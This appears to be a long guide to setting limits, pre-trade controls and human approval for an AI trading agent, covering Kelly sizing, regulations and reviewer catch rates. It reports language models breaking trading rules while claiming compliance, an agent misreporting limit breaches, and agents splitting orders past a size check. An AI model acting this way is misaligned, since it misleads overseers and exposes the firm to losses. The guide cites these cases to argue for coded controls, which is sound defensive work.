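| Position cap of $10,000 | A share can fall 20% overnight | The cap halves to $5,000 |
| Volatility cap of $21,500 | Daily volatility is 2% | The cap halves to about $10,750, but the $10,000 cap still applies |
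| Liquidity cap of $4,000 | The firm can safely hold 1% of a day's trading | The cap rises to $8,000, with no effect on large companies |
| Normal costs of $100 a day | Slippage is 0.05% and the agent sends 20 orders | Costs rise to $200 a day |
| Daily loss limit reached on fewer than one normal day in 100 | Daily volatility is 2% and all five shares move together | The agent stops on about one normal day in ten |
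| Budget lasts 25 days | The error rate is 1% and each error costs $2,000 | The budget lasts 12 or 13 days |

The position cap is most sensitive to the assumed overnight fall, which the firm can't measure by testing the agent. The firm could look up the largest overnight falls in the shares it plans to trade and assume a fall close to the worst of them. If it wanted to survive the complete failure of a company, it would assume a fall of 100%, which would make the cap $2,000.

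How long the budget lasts is even less certain, because the error rate and the loss per error could each easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The firm can replace these guesses with measurements after a few weeks of trading.

### The Kelly formula and a tool with no proven advantage

Gamblers and investors often use the Kelly formula to decide how much to stake. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in 1956. It gives the stake that makes a bettor's money grow fastest over many bets. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, begin with a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it. If the bettor wins with probability *p*, loses with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, and stakes a fraction *f* of the money each time, the average growth rate per bet is:

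*G* = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + *q* ln(1 − *f*)

The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero, which means *p*/(1 + *f*) = *q*/(1 − *f*), so *f* = *p* − *q*. If a win pays *B* times the stake, the formula becomes *f* = (*Bp* − *q*)/*B*, which is the edge (the average gain per dollar staked) divided by the odds.

A blackjack player who counts cards might win 51% of the time. The Kelly stake is then 0.51 − 0.49 = 2% of the player's money, or $20,000 out of $1,000,000. For shares, the stake is the amount the trader could lose, usually less than the size of the position. If each trade gains or loses 20%, a $20,000 stake means a $100,000 position.

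With a 50% chance of winning, the formula gives a stake of zero. Below 50% the result is negative, and the bettor should not play. Trading costs raise this threshold. If a typical trade gains or loses 1% of the position, and buying and selling together cost 0.1%, the agent has to be right 55% of the time to break even.

No test in the previous section could show that a trading agent had an advantage, and live records are no more encouraging. One of the two fleets Barton and colleagues studied traded crypto futures, mostly with simulated money. It lost $217,000 in about seven weeks, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. About 41% of its completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of human retail traders.

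*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models size bets. Each model had to grow a sum of money by betting on a simulated season of English football at real bookmakers' odds. Every model lost money on average, and the best lost 8%. The task was hard because the bookmakers' margin was about 5.3% and the models had to bet on every matchday. The newer models that have since replaced them may do better. But the tested models also allowed too little for errors in their own estimates, so a firm should not let an agent calculate its own Kelly stake.

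The Kelly stake for the example agent is thus zero. The firm may still have good reason to trade, because the formula assumes that the bettor already knows the odds and learns nothing from betting, whereas the firm has to send orders to find out what prices they get. It should therefore treat the first stake as money spent on information, and ask what it will learn from it.

Suppose, for example, that slippage averages 0.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.2% between orders. To estimate the average to within 0.02 percentage points with 95% confidence, the firm needs about (1.96 × 0.2 ÷ 0.02)² = 384 independent orders. At 20 orders a day this takes about four weeks, and at $5 an order it costs about $1,900. The firm would learn almost nothing about the agent's skill in that time, but the cost seems reasonable because the estimate replaces a guess that affects every later decision about the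 agent.

### Fractional Kelly, once there is evidence

If the agent eventually shows an advantage, the firm could use the Kelly formula but should stake only part of the amount it gives. The table shows typical (median) results for the 51% bet.

| Stake each time | Compared with Kelly | $1,000,000 after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Half | $1,160,000 |
| 2% | Full | $1,220,000 |
| 4% | Double | $1,000,000 |
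| 6% | Triple | $550,000 |

Half the Kelly stake keeps about three quarters of the growth rate and halves the swings. Double the Kelly stake gives no growth, and anything above that loses money over time, even though every bet favours the bettor.

A small error in the estimated win rate can double the stake. If the firm believes the agent wins 52% of the time and the true figure is 51%, the Kelly formula gives a stake of 4% instead of 2%. Staking half the calculated amount would then give the optimal 2%. *Optimal Betting* (2025) describes supporting research, in which staking a fraction of the Kelly amount is equivalent to reducing the estimate of expected returns and then staking the full amount.

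The right fraction of the Kelly amount depends on how uncertain the firm's estimate of the tool's Sharpe ratio is. *The Axiomatic Trader* (Li, 2026) gives the fraction as *s*²/(*s*² + *τ*²), where *s* is the tool's true Sharpe ratio (its average gain divided by the standard deviation of its gains) and *τ* is the standard error of the firm's estimate of *s*. If the firm stakes a fraction *c* of the Kelly amount based on its estimate, its expected growth rate is *cs*² − *c*²(*s*² + *τ*²)/2, which is highest at Li's fraction. When *τ* equals *s*, that fraction is one half, and staking the full Kelly amount gives no growth on average. Li treats half Kelly as the ceiling for researchers who have tried as many strategies, or fitted as complex a model, as their data can support.

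These fractions are small for short records. If an agent's true advantage over its benchmark is 2.5 percentage points a month, with a standard deviation of 10 points, *s* is 0.25. The standard error after *n* months is about 1/√*n*. One month of results would justify about 6% of the Kelly stake, 16 months half and 64 months 80%. These fractions are too high for a real trial, because the firm does not know that the advantage exists.

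Experienced investors often stake well below half the Kelly amount. Ziemba and MacLean describe a purchase by the investor Mohnish Pabrai that had an 80% chance of at least doubling in two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of wealth, and Pabrai invested 10%. According to Grady and colleagues, Bill Benter, who built a computer model to bet on Hong Kong horse races, also used fractional Kelly and capped his bets because large ones would have moved the odds.

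*Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner, 2017) concludes that Kelly theory can be too cautious. It compares the stake calculated from the true range of outcomes with the stake calculated from a sample of results. In many cases the first is much smaller, and when outcomes have no limits, the theory can rule out betting entirely. This result is also a reason for care with a new trading agent, because a short record probably contains no disasters and a Kelly stake based on it will tend to be too large.

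### The 1% and 2% rules

Many traders follow a simpler rule and risk no more than 1% or 2% of their account on any trade. The rule is a custom, and no theory of position size gives the same percentage for every trader. The best argument for it is that it helps an account survive a run of losses. After ten losses in a row, a trader who risks 2% of what remains each time has lost 18% of the account, while one who risks 10% has lost 65%.

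The 2% figure happens to equal the Kelly stake for a bettor who wins 51% of even-money bets. But a trader who follows the rule stakes 2% even without an advantage, and the Kelly stake with a 50% win rate is zero. The rule also doesn't limit the number of trades, so an agent that risked 2% on each of 20 trades in a day could lose about a third of the account.

People also disagree about what the percentage measures. Some apply it to position size, so 2% of the example account allows $20,000 of shares. Others apply it to the planned loss. With a $50 share and a stop-loss order at $47, the planned loss is 6% of the position, so a trader willing to lose $20,000 could buy about $333,000 of shares. If the share opened at $40, the loss would be about $67,000, or nearly 7% of the account. The example agent's $10,000 cap is 1% of the account by position size but only 0.2% by assumed loss, so it is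 stricter than either version of the rule.

### Numbers set by official bodies

Regulators in Europe require starting limits but leave the amounts to the firm. The UK's version of Article 8 of RTS 6, *Controlled deployment of algorithms* (2020), requires a firm to set limits before it deploys a trading algorithm. These cover the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the strategy's positions, and the number of trading venues. In the introduction to the EU's version, the European Commission asks for "cautious limits", even when the algorithm has already worked well on another venue.

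ESMA expects each firm to choose its own method for setting pre-trade controls and to document the reasons with quantitative data. The method should account for the firm's risk tolerance and the liquidity, volatility and price of what it trades. It should also account for the full range of signals the system might act on and whether the technology generating them is deterministic. A language model usually is not deterministic, so an estimate based only on its past orders may be too low. ESMA also considers it good practice to measure the market impact of orders during the day and update the controls accordingly.

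India has set a numerical threshold for registering trading algorithms, rather than for limiting positions or losses. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) introduced a framework for retail investors in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading* explains the threshold that the National Stock Exchange (NSE) published that May. Investors who build their own algorithm must register it if it sends more than 10 orders a second to an exchange. Brokers must monitor orders and reject those above that rate from unregistered algorithms. Slower algorithms need no registration, but brokers still label their orders as algorithmic. The framework has applied in full since 1 April 2026, according to Priya's *SEBI Extends Timeline for Retail Algo Trading Framework*.

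Ten orders a second is far too high to serve as a loss limit. At that threshold, an agent sending $10,000 orders could trade $30 million in five minutes. At a cost of 0.2%, it would lose $60,000, six times the example firm's budget. Another Indian rule probably does more to limit the cost of each order. NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) confirms that algorithms may not send market orders, so every order must include a worst acceptable price.

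SEBI also changed its penalties for traders who send many orders but complete few trades. Since 6 April 2026, it has exempted share-option orders priced within 40% of the last traded price or 20 rupees, whichever is wider. This rule concerns the load that orders place on the exchange, and a firm could not use it to choose a position size.

### What small limits hide

A successful trial with $10,000 orders may not reliably predict how the agent would do with larger ones, because large orders move the price against the sender. Xia and colleagues list this market impact among the main obstacles for trading agents. One common approximation multiplies a stock's daily volatility by the square root of the order's fraction of daily trading. For a stock with 2% volatility and $100 million of daily trading, a $10,000 order would move the price by about 0.02% and cost $2. A $1,000,000 order would move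 it by about 0.2% and cost $2,000. If the strategy gained 0.1% a trade before impact, it would make $8 on the small order and lose $1,000 on the large one.

Before raising a limit, the firm can estimate the price impact of orders at the larger size. It could also send a few larger orders during the trial, with a person approving each one, and compare the prices it gets with the estimate. Starting with large orders would let the firm measure the impact sooner, but each measurement would cost more.

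Rare losses are harder to deal with because a short trial may not include any. In the crypto futures fleet studied by Barton and colleagues, the trading system forcibly closed 3.2% of positions, and these accounted for 74% of gross losses. If such losses were spread evenly, a trial of 20 positions would have about a 52% chance of including none. The example agent cannot borrow, so it will not face that kind of forced sale, but an overnight fall could have a similar effect on its results. An agent might gain $50 on 97 trades out of 100 and lose $2,000 on the other three. It would lose $11.50 a trade on average but still have a 54% chance of showing a profit after 20 trades.

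Larger positions would not make the trial more likely to include a rare loss, because that chance depends on how many positions the agent takes and for how long. With $100,000 positions, a 20% fall would cost $20,000 instead of $2,000. The limit on the number of orders does make the trial less likely to include a rare loss, but the firm can compensate by running the trial for longer and simulating large falls in its stress tests.

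The calculation can also deduct an allowance for losses that have not happened yet. After 100 trades without a $2,000 loss, the rate of such losses could still be about 3%, which would cost an average of $60 a trade. Even if the agent had gained $50 on every one of those trades, that would not yet show that it makes money.

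## Automatic controls between the model and the market

Once the firm has chosen its limits, it needs software that applies them to every order. These pre-trade controls run between the agent and the broker, in a program the agent cannot change. Only that program should hold the login for placing orders with the broker, because an agent that also has the login can bypass the checks.

### One order through seven checks

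Suppose the agent proposes to buy 100 shares of a large company at a limit price of $50.20, when the last trade was at $50. It already holds 60 of these shares and has an open order for 30 more at $50. The proposed order passes every check.

| Check | This order | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted instrument | One of the 500 largest US companies | Those 500 shares; no short sales |
| Price range | 0.4% above the last price | 1% either side |
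| Order size | $5,020 | $10,000 |
| Resulting position, with open orders | $3,000 + $1,500 + $5,020 = $9,520 | $10,000 |
| Daily loss | $400 so far | $2,500 |
| Order rate | Eighth order today, first in the past ten minutes | 20 a day, three in ten minutes |
| Duplicates | No matching order in the past 15 minutes | None in 15 minutes |

The instrument check compares each order with the validator's list and rejects options, leveraged funds and ticker symbols the model has invented. It also rejects a sale of more shares than the agent holds. It can't catch a purchase of the wrong company if that company is on the list. The risk function should maintain a list of permitted shares, not forbidden ones, so that the software rejects any new product until someone adds it.

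The price check, which traders call a collar, stops an order entered at $502 instead of $50.20. A market order has no price to compare, so the firm should reject market orders. The check can also fail if its reference price is out of date. If the price feed froze at $50 and the share has since fallen to $40, the agent can still bid $50.20, about 25% above the market, so the software should check the age of the price first.

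The width of the collar depends on how much a share normally moves. With 2% daily volatility, a typical move in one minute is about 0.1% (2% ÷ √390, since the US trading day has 390 minutes), so a 1% collar leaves plenty of room. A share with 6% volatility moves about 0.3% a minute and may need a wider collar. The collar should be measured from the latest price, because one measured from the previous day's close would block the agent from selling a share that opened 20% lower.

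The size check catches the conversion fault that turns a $5,000 purchase into an order for 5,000 shares. It misses mistakes below the cap, such as a $500 order that becomes $5,000. The firm can catch more of these by basing the cap on the agent's orders in paper trading. If the largest sensible order was $6,000, a cap of $7,000 would be better than $10,000.

### Adding orders together

Because the size check looks at each order separately, it rejects a single order for $60,000 of one stock but accepts six orders of $10,000. Nandi and colleagues describe the same gap in their simulated market, where a control of this kind rejects an order for 60 units but accepts six orders for 10. An agent may split an order this way without trying to evade the limit, simply by reading the rejection message and trying again with a smaller order.

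A position check closes the gap only if it counts open orders as well as completed trades. In the table, the agent sends all six orders before any of them trades.

| | Size check alone | Position check, completed trades only | Position check with open orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10,000 order | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Next five orders | Accepts | Accepts, because the agent still holds nothing | Rejects, because the total would be $20,000 |
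| Most the agent could buy | $60,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 |

The software should count an order toward the limit from the moment it sends the order until the broker confirms a cancellation. It should not subtract open sales from open purchases. If the agent holds $10,000 of a share, has an open order to sell $5,000 and orders another $5,000, the purchase may go through first and leave it with $15,000. If the firm runs two agents, it needs a combined limit as well as one for each.

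When a firm splits a large order, ESMA expects it to apply value and volume limits to both the original order and the smaller "child" orders, and to check the running total of child orders against the original. A check like this could have stopped Knight Capital's router, which kept sending child orders after it had filled the customers' orders.

The position check misses the combined risk of holding shares that tend to fall together, such as those of five banks. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Raven that bets on future events. Its code caps the total money at risk across related bets on the same event. A firm that trades shares could similarly cap the money it has at risk in each industry.

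### Losses, order rates and duplicates

The daily loss check adds the day's completed losses to any fall in the value of open positions. Once the total reaches $2,500, the software rejects purchases but still accepts sales, so the agent can reduce its risk. The limit is based on the normal daily movement of the agent's holdings. The total resets each morning, so an agent that lost $2,400 a day for four days would use up $9,600 of its $10,000 budget without reaching the limit. The firm therefore also needs a running total of losses for the whole trial.

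The rate check stops the agent when a fault makes it trade over and over, but it does not catch a single bad order. The daily cap limits the total number of orders, and a ten-minute cap stops a faulty agent sooner. The firm can set the ten-minute cap a little above the number of orders in the busiest ten minutes of paper trading. Changes to existing orders should count too, because a faulty agent might amend the same order hundreds of times. Cancellations should always go through so that the agent can withdraw a mistaken order.

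The duplicate check compares an order's share, direction, quantity and price with those of recent orders. It is meant to catch an agent that resends an order after receiving no confirmation. It misses the repeat if the model changes the quantity from 100 to 101, or if the repeat arrives after the check's time window. In paper trading by Yu and colleagues, agents took nearly nine minutes on average to go from a decision to a trade, so a one-minute window would miss many repeats. But a 15-minute window may block a second purchase that the agent intended. A more precise method is for the order software to number each decision and reuse that number when it retries. It can then reject a repeated number however late it arrives.

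### What the law requires for every order

In the US, the main law is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight was penalized for violating. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the rule covers every securities order a broker sends to an exchange or similar trading system, whether a person or a program generated it. The rule does not cover ordinary futures contracts. The broker has to reject a bad order before it reaches the exchange, so sending the order and immediately cancelling it does not comply.

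In the EU, Article 15 of RTS 6 applies to investment firms that use trading algorithms. ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if a computer chooses something such as an order's price, quantity or timing, even if a person authorises each order. A firm therefore can't avoid the controls in Article 15 by adding an approval step.

The table compares the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) with the UK's version of Article 15 in *Resilience of Trading Systems*.

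| Check | Rule 15c3-5 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted instrument | Block securities that the broker or customer may not trade | Block instruments that the trader has no permission to trade |
| Price range | Reject orders outside suitable price limits | Price collars that differ by instrument, for each order and over a period |
| Order size | Reject orders outside suitable size limits | Maximum value and maximum quantity |
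| Position, with open orders | Total credit or capital limit for each customer and for the broker | Market and credit risk limits; orders count towards pre-trade limits as soon as the firm sends them |
| Daily loss | Not named | Not named, but block orders that threaten the firm's own risk limits |
| Order rate | No separate cap | Cap on new orders, changes and cancellations; automatic shutdown after a set number of repeats |
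| Duplicates | Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Not named, but the shutdown rule limits repeats |

After the automatic shutdown, only a designated staff member may turn the system back on. Neither law sets amounts for any of these limits.

The US rule aims to limit the broker's exposure. A broker could reasonably set a credit limit of $1,000,000 for the example firm, since the firm has that much in its account. The agent could then lose its $10,000 budget many times over without exceeding the broker's limit. Article 15 requires the trading firm itself to set limits that reflect its capital, strategy, risk tolerance and experience with algorithms. Such limits are closer to what the example firm needs, even though it trades only in the US.

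Both sets of rules also cover who controls the settings. Under the US rule, the broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of them. It may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it must keep the financial ones. ESMA expects a broker that gives clients direct access to the market to run controls separate from the clients' own, and says firms should not rely solely on the exchange's controls. As a result, several programs may check the same order, which is useful because a fault in one does not disable the others.

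### Hard blocks, soft blocks and who may change them

A hard block rejects an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block holds the order and warns the trader, who can then confirm or drop it. ESMA's 2026 briefing says firms must have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft blocks with lower thresholds. The example firm might set a soft block at $8,000 and a hard block at $10,000.

Under ESMA's definition, the trading desk cannot override a hard block, even with someone else's consent. Traders should also not be able to get around it by splitting the order. Where possible, the firm should write the limit into the algorithm's code.

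A soft block works for an agent only if the warning goes to a person. Wang and Saxena point out that tastytrade's trial run, which the agent can complete by itself, stops a careless agent but not one an attacker is steering. People can also dismiss warnings without reading them properly, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022. ESMA recommends making the trader take an active step, such as re-entering the order details.

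The trading, risk and compliance functions should set the thresholds together, with support from IT. Each firm decides how often to recalibrate them, depending on how quickly its markets and trading signals change. Counts of blocked orders help firms recalibrate. If the size check rejects several orders a week that staff consider sensible, the cap may be too low. A sudden jump in rejections more likely means something has changed in the agent or its data. ESMA wants repeated soft blocks to alert the staff who monitor trading.

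Suppose the agent reaches its $10,000 cap at 11 a.m., and the head of trading wants to raise it to $15,000 to buy more before the price goes up. Under ESMA's guidance, the head of trading can't do this alone, because any change to a hard block needs a thorough review involving risk and compliance. Article 15 does allow a temporary exception for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, but the cap stays at $10,000 for the next order. The risk function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

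The SEC staff are more flexible and let a broker raise a credit or capital limit after it has started blocking orders, if the increase is appropriate and the broker records its reasons. The EU approach is safer for a new agent, because people are most likely to want a higher limit just after the current one has blocked a trade they like, which is a bad time to judge whether the limit was right.

### Why limits belong in code

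Experiments suggest that if a firm put the same limits in the agent's instructions instead of building controls, the agent would sometimes break them. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models $100,000 of simulated money and repeated the trading rules in every prompt. Separate code checked each order. On average, it rejected 8.9% of the orders in a session with GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% with Claude Fable and 18.9% with Kimi K3.

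Astra's result looks better than it should because the 42.5% of sessions in which it placed no orders were counted as sessions without rejections. In the sessions where it traded, the rate was about 15%.

One example from an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, shows that an agent can recognise a rule and still break it. The prompt banned trades at prices more than 10% from the previous close, and the share had risen 15.4%. In its explanation, the model wrote that this was far above the limit, but then claimed that its order complied with every rule. It tried to sell 900 shares at that price.

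These rates are probably higher than a firm would see in ordinary trading, because the researchers added 15% price jumps to test the rules and told some agents to maximise profit or avoid detection. The prompts also left out facts that the code used, such as how many shares the agent had bought that day. When the researchers supplied them, the rates were still 7.8% for Astra and 12.3% for Claude Fable. At 8%, an agent that sends 20 orders a day would attempt one or two forbidden ones.

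*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on future events. Code stopped each model from putting more than 15% of its account into one market or spending money it did not have. The prompt also gave general advice on position size and risk. Wang and colleagues report that the models frequently ignored this advice and that only the coded limits constrained them.

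Each of the six models lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its account in 57 days. The coded limits worked as designed, but they applied to single markets and available cash, not total losses, so the models could keep losing money on one bet after another. Wang and Saxena recommend coded limits on daily losses, position size and the loss from each trade.

A firm can't check compliance by reading an agent's explanations. In *LiveMACE* (2026), a test of trading agents in changing markets, one agent followed every rule without mentioning any of them. Another reported that two of its holdings had broken a limit when neither had.

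Some firms might use a second language model to check the first one's orders. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) argues that this cannot satisfy the US market access rule, because even a filter that stops 99.9% of bad orders does not guarantee compliance. This legal argument seems too strong, since the rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", not perfect. A better, practical argument against using a model is that code can tell whether $5,020 is more than $10,000 without ever making a mistake.

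A model that reviews orders may also make more mistakes when it sees the trader's reasoning. Luo and colleagues asked models to review 128 orders that the code had rejected. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 when it saw the rules, the account and the order, and 19 when it also saw the trader's reasoning. An instruction to check each rule explicitly brought this down to 2. The other three models showed no clear effect.

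Xia and colleagues describe prototypes in which a language model translates a firm's written policy into limits for the software to enforce. The model may translate the same policy differently each time. If a firm does this, a person should check the limits once, and the software should then use them until someone approves a change.

### The DXRG record

The largest record of how settings and instructions affect trading agents is a September 2026 paper by Barton and colleagues at DX Research Group (DXRG), the laboratory that built both systems it studied. The paper covers about six months.

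| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August |
| Agents | 3,505 "vaults", or accounts that users funded | 500 to 599 in total, about 100 active at a time |
| Market | 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes or trends) | About 100 perpetual futures, which have no expiry date and allow leverage |
| Money | Real | Mostly simulated, with $10,000 per account |

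In both systems, users wrote a strategy in words and set five sliders, including one for risk and one for how often to trade. An earlier paper on the first system, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (T.J., 2026), concluded that the system's reliability came from the software around the model, not from the model alone.

The findings on risk come from 6,400 positions that agents in the second system had closed by 24 July. The researchers divided these into six equal groups by market volatility over the previous 24 hours. Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the top group as in the bottom one, but median leverage was 5 times in all six. The agents took larger positions in more volatile markets, with a median of $5,000 in the most volatile group and $3,500 in the calmest. The trading venue forcibly closed, or liquidated, 4.3% of positions in the most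 volatile group and 0.7% in the calmest.

Leverage depended mostly on how users had set up their agents. Each step on the risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 (62%) came from agents that followed price trends and had the trading frequency slider at its maximum. These agents held only about 11% of the positions, and roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with just over 1% of all others. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings held 411 positions and had no liquidations. Users who chose the maximum may have differed in other ways, so the slider may not be the whole cause. Still, a validator could block this combination of settings before launch.

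DXRG also tried to make agents more careful by instructing them to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation. They did this in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but chose the same position sizes as before. Positions opened with the statement were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for those opened without it. The researchers think agents tended to make the statement when they were already planning an aggressive trade, so it probably did not cause the extra liquidations.

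Agents do respond to what users write. When users named a leverage figure, the agents followed it closely. In the second system, written strategies also overrode the slider for trading frequency, while in the first system the sliders limited the effect of the text. A firm that wants a limit to hold regardless of what users write has to build the software to enforce it.

A simple mechanical rule did better than the written warning. The researchers replayed past positions with a stop and a target fixed at entry, which closed the position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. This improved the result by an average of 39 basis points (0.39 percentage points) per position, or $39 on a $10,000 position, with a 95% range of about 21 to 57 basis points. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations.

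Like the simulated accounts, the replay left out slippage, which would reduce the benefit in a real market, though earlier liquidations on a real venue might increase it. The rule reduced losses but did not produce a profit. The researchers tried 16 ways of closing positions, and even the best lost about 10 basis points per position on average.

The researchers compared eight types of strategy, six prompt templates and nine groups of users. No group of agents showed a reliable advantage in choosing trades, and the researchers could not show that any of them made money. DXRG builds the surrounding software, so it has an interest in concluding that this software matters, but it also published its own losses and retracted three of its earlier results.

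### What the controls cost

Controls also block some good trades. In tests by Nandi and colleagues, for example, controls reduced one model's useful trading by about 15%. Zhang and colleagues accept that their 15% cap has a similar drawback. In their example, a model correctly estimates a 90% chance of an event when the market price implies 60%. Under the Kelly formula, the stake would be (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 75% of the account, five times the cap. But the smaller stake is a drawback only if the model's estimate is right, and all six models in that test lost money.

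A control is more dangerous when it blocks a sale that would reduce risk. This can happen if the daily loss check rejects all orders instead of only purchases, or if the control software crashes. After a crash, the safest default is to send no orders, but the agent then can't sell what it holds. Staff need another way to sell, such as the broker's website or trading desk, and the firm should practise using it before launch.

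Protective orders can also fail to attach. In one 48-hour period, 24 of the 35 positions that DXRG's agents opened had no protective stop, because the orders hit a quota and the software did not retry them after the error. The researchers' solution is to open the position and attach the stop in a single step, so that neither can happen without the other. If a broker does not offer this, the firm's software can check for the stop a few seconds after each purchase and, if it is missing, alert staff and sell the shares. The example firm's position cap already assumes that a stop gives no protection overnight, so a missing stop would not increase the overnight loss the firm had planned for.

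## When a person must approve an order

Automatic controls can reject an order that is too large, but they will accept a purchase of the wrong company if that company is on the permitted list. A person who reads the order first may notice the mistake. However, review delays the trade and reviewers miss many errors, so the firm has to decide which orders are worth reviewing.

### Comparing the saving with the cost

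The firm should require approval when:

chance that the order is wrong × loss if it is wrong × chance that the reviewer notices > cost of review and delay

Suppose 1% of the example agent's orders are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them. Each review costs $6, made up of $3 for two minutes of the reviewer's time and $3 for the average cost of the delay. Review then pays if a wrong order would lose more than:

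$6 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = $1,200

The firm assumed a 20% overnight fall when it set its position cap. If a wrong order loses the same share of its value, a $6,000 order would lose $1,200. The firm would therefore send orders between $6,000 and the $10,000 cap to a reviewer and let smaller ones through.

A tired reviewer might catch only one wrong order in ten. Review would then be worth its cost only if the loss from a wrong order exceeded $6,000, which corresponds to a $30,000 order. This is three times the position cap, so review would cost more than it saves at any permitted size.

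The 20% loss is a cautious assumption. If someone notices the mistake the same day, the loss is typically about 2%. At that level, even the reviewer who catches half of the mistakes is worth paying only for orders above $60,000. Review is therefore most useful for mistakes that nobody would otherwise find before the next morning.

The firm can make better use of a reviewer by choosing more carefully which orders to have checked. Suppose its software flags unusual orders, such as a purchase in an industry the strategy never mentions, and one flagged order in ten is wrong. If each review costs $6 and the reviewer catches half of the wrong orders, reviewing flagged orders is worth paying for when a mistake would lose more than $120, or 2% of a $6,000 order. Reviewing one flagged order a day costs $6, while reviewing all 20 orders costs $120, which is more than the agent's normal trading costs.

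The reviewer will also reject some good orders. This costs little at first, because the agent has not shown that its orders make money.

### How often people approve without looking

Studies of AI agents outside trading give some idea of how many mistakes reviewers catch. The largest experiment involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user's permission before running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so neither figure proves that users were careless.

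Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

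Real users might do better, since the testers had none of their own work at stake. Anthropic also used the result to support a product decision to let an automated reviewer replace most of these requests.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports much better results with a different design. In the experiment, 113 participants who did not work in software each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Of these participants, 21% let the agent announce publicly that they were travelling, 35% let it read their bank transactions and 88% let it call the airport. Some may have wanted the call, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

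The table applies these results to the example agent, with the same 1% error rate, $6 cost and 20% loss.

| Reviewer | Mistakes caught | Review pays for orders above |
|---|---|---|
| Participants asked about every action (Yan) | 60% | $5,000 |
| Testers early in a session (Anthropic) | 17% | $17,600 |
| All testers (Anthropic) | 13.6% | $22,100 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests (Anthropic) | 5% | $60,000 |

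Only the first reviewer would be worth paying under the $10,000 cap. The two studies' results probably differ for several reasons. Yan's participants only had to supervise. They read plain descriptions of each action and had seven chances to object within 18 requests. Anthropic's testers were busy with other work and saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. A trader who approves an agent's orders between other tasks is closer to Anthropic's testers.

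Yan's participants spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. A review that quick would cost the trading firm perhaps 20 cents in wages, but the order would still have to wait for a reviewer. If the delay costs $3 and the reviewer catches one mistake in ten, review is worth its cost only for orders above $16,000.

Fewer approval requests do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Another 35 of Yan's participants wrote rules in advance, telling the agent to act, ask or never act in each of four categories, such as spending money. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The approval rates are not strictly comparable, because these participants did not see the actions their rules had already blocked or allowed.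 But their overall rate of blocking the seven unrequested actions was also about 20 percentage points lower.

People may also turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents that work with users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining its effect. The study covers only reported incidents, so it cannot show how often either practice causes harm. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that the only alternative in many commercial agents is review by another AI model, over which the user may have little or no control.

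That kind of review may still help. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, though the version in the earlier Anthropic article missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. A trading firm could use a second model to flag orders that don't fit the strategy, and enforce numerical limits in code. The firm would first have to test the model on trades, because all these results come from programming.

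The firm can test its own reviewers the same way, by occasionally placing a deliberately wrong order in the approval queue. The order software must reject this order even if the reviewer approves it. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 such orders, the reviewer's true catch rate is probably between about 27% and 73%.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a bank holiday in 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, later fined the broker a total of £61.6 million. The account below draws on each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024).

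The trader was selling a basket of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system at 8:54 a.m. The trader entered 58 million in the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684.

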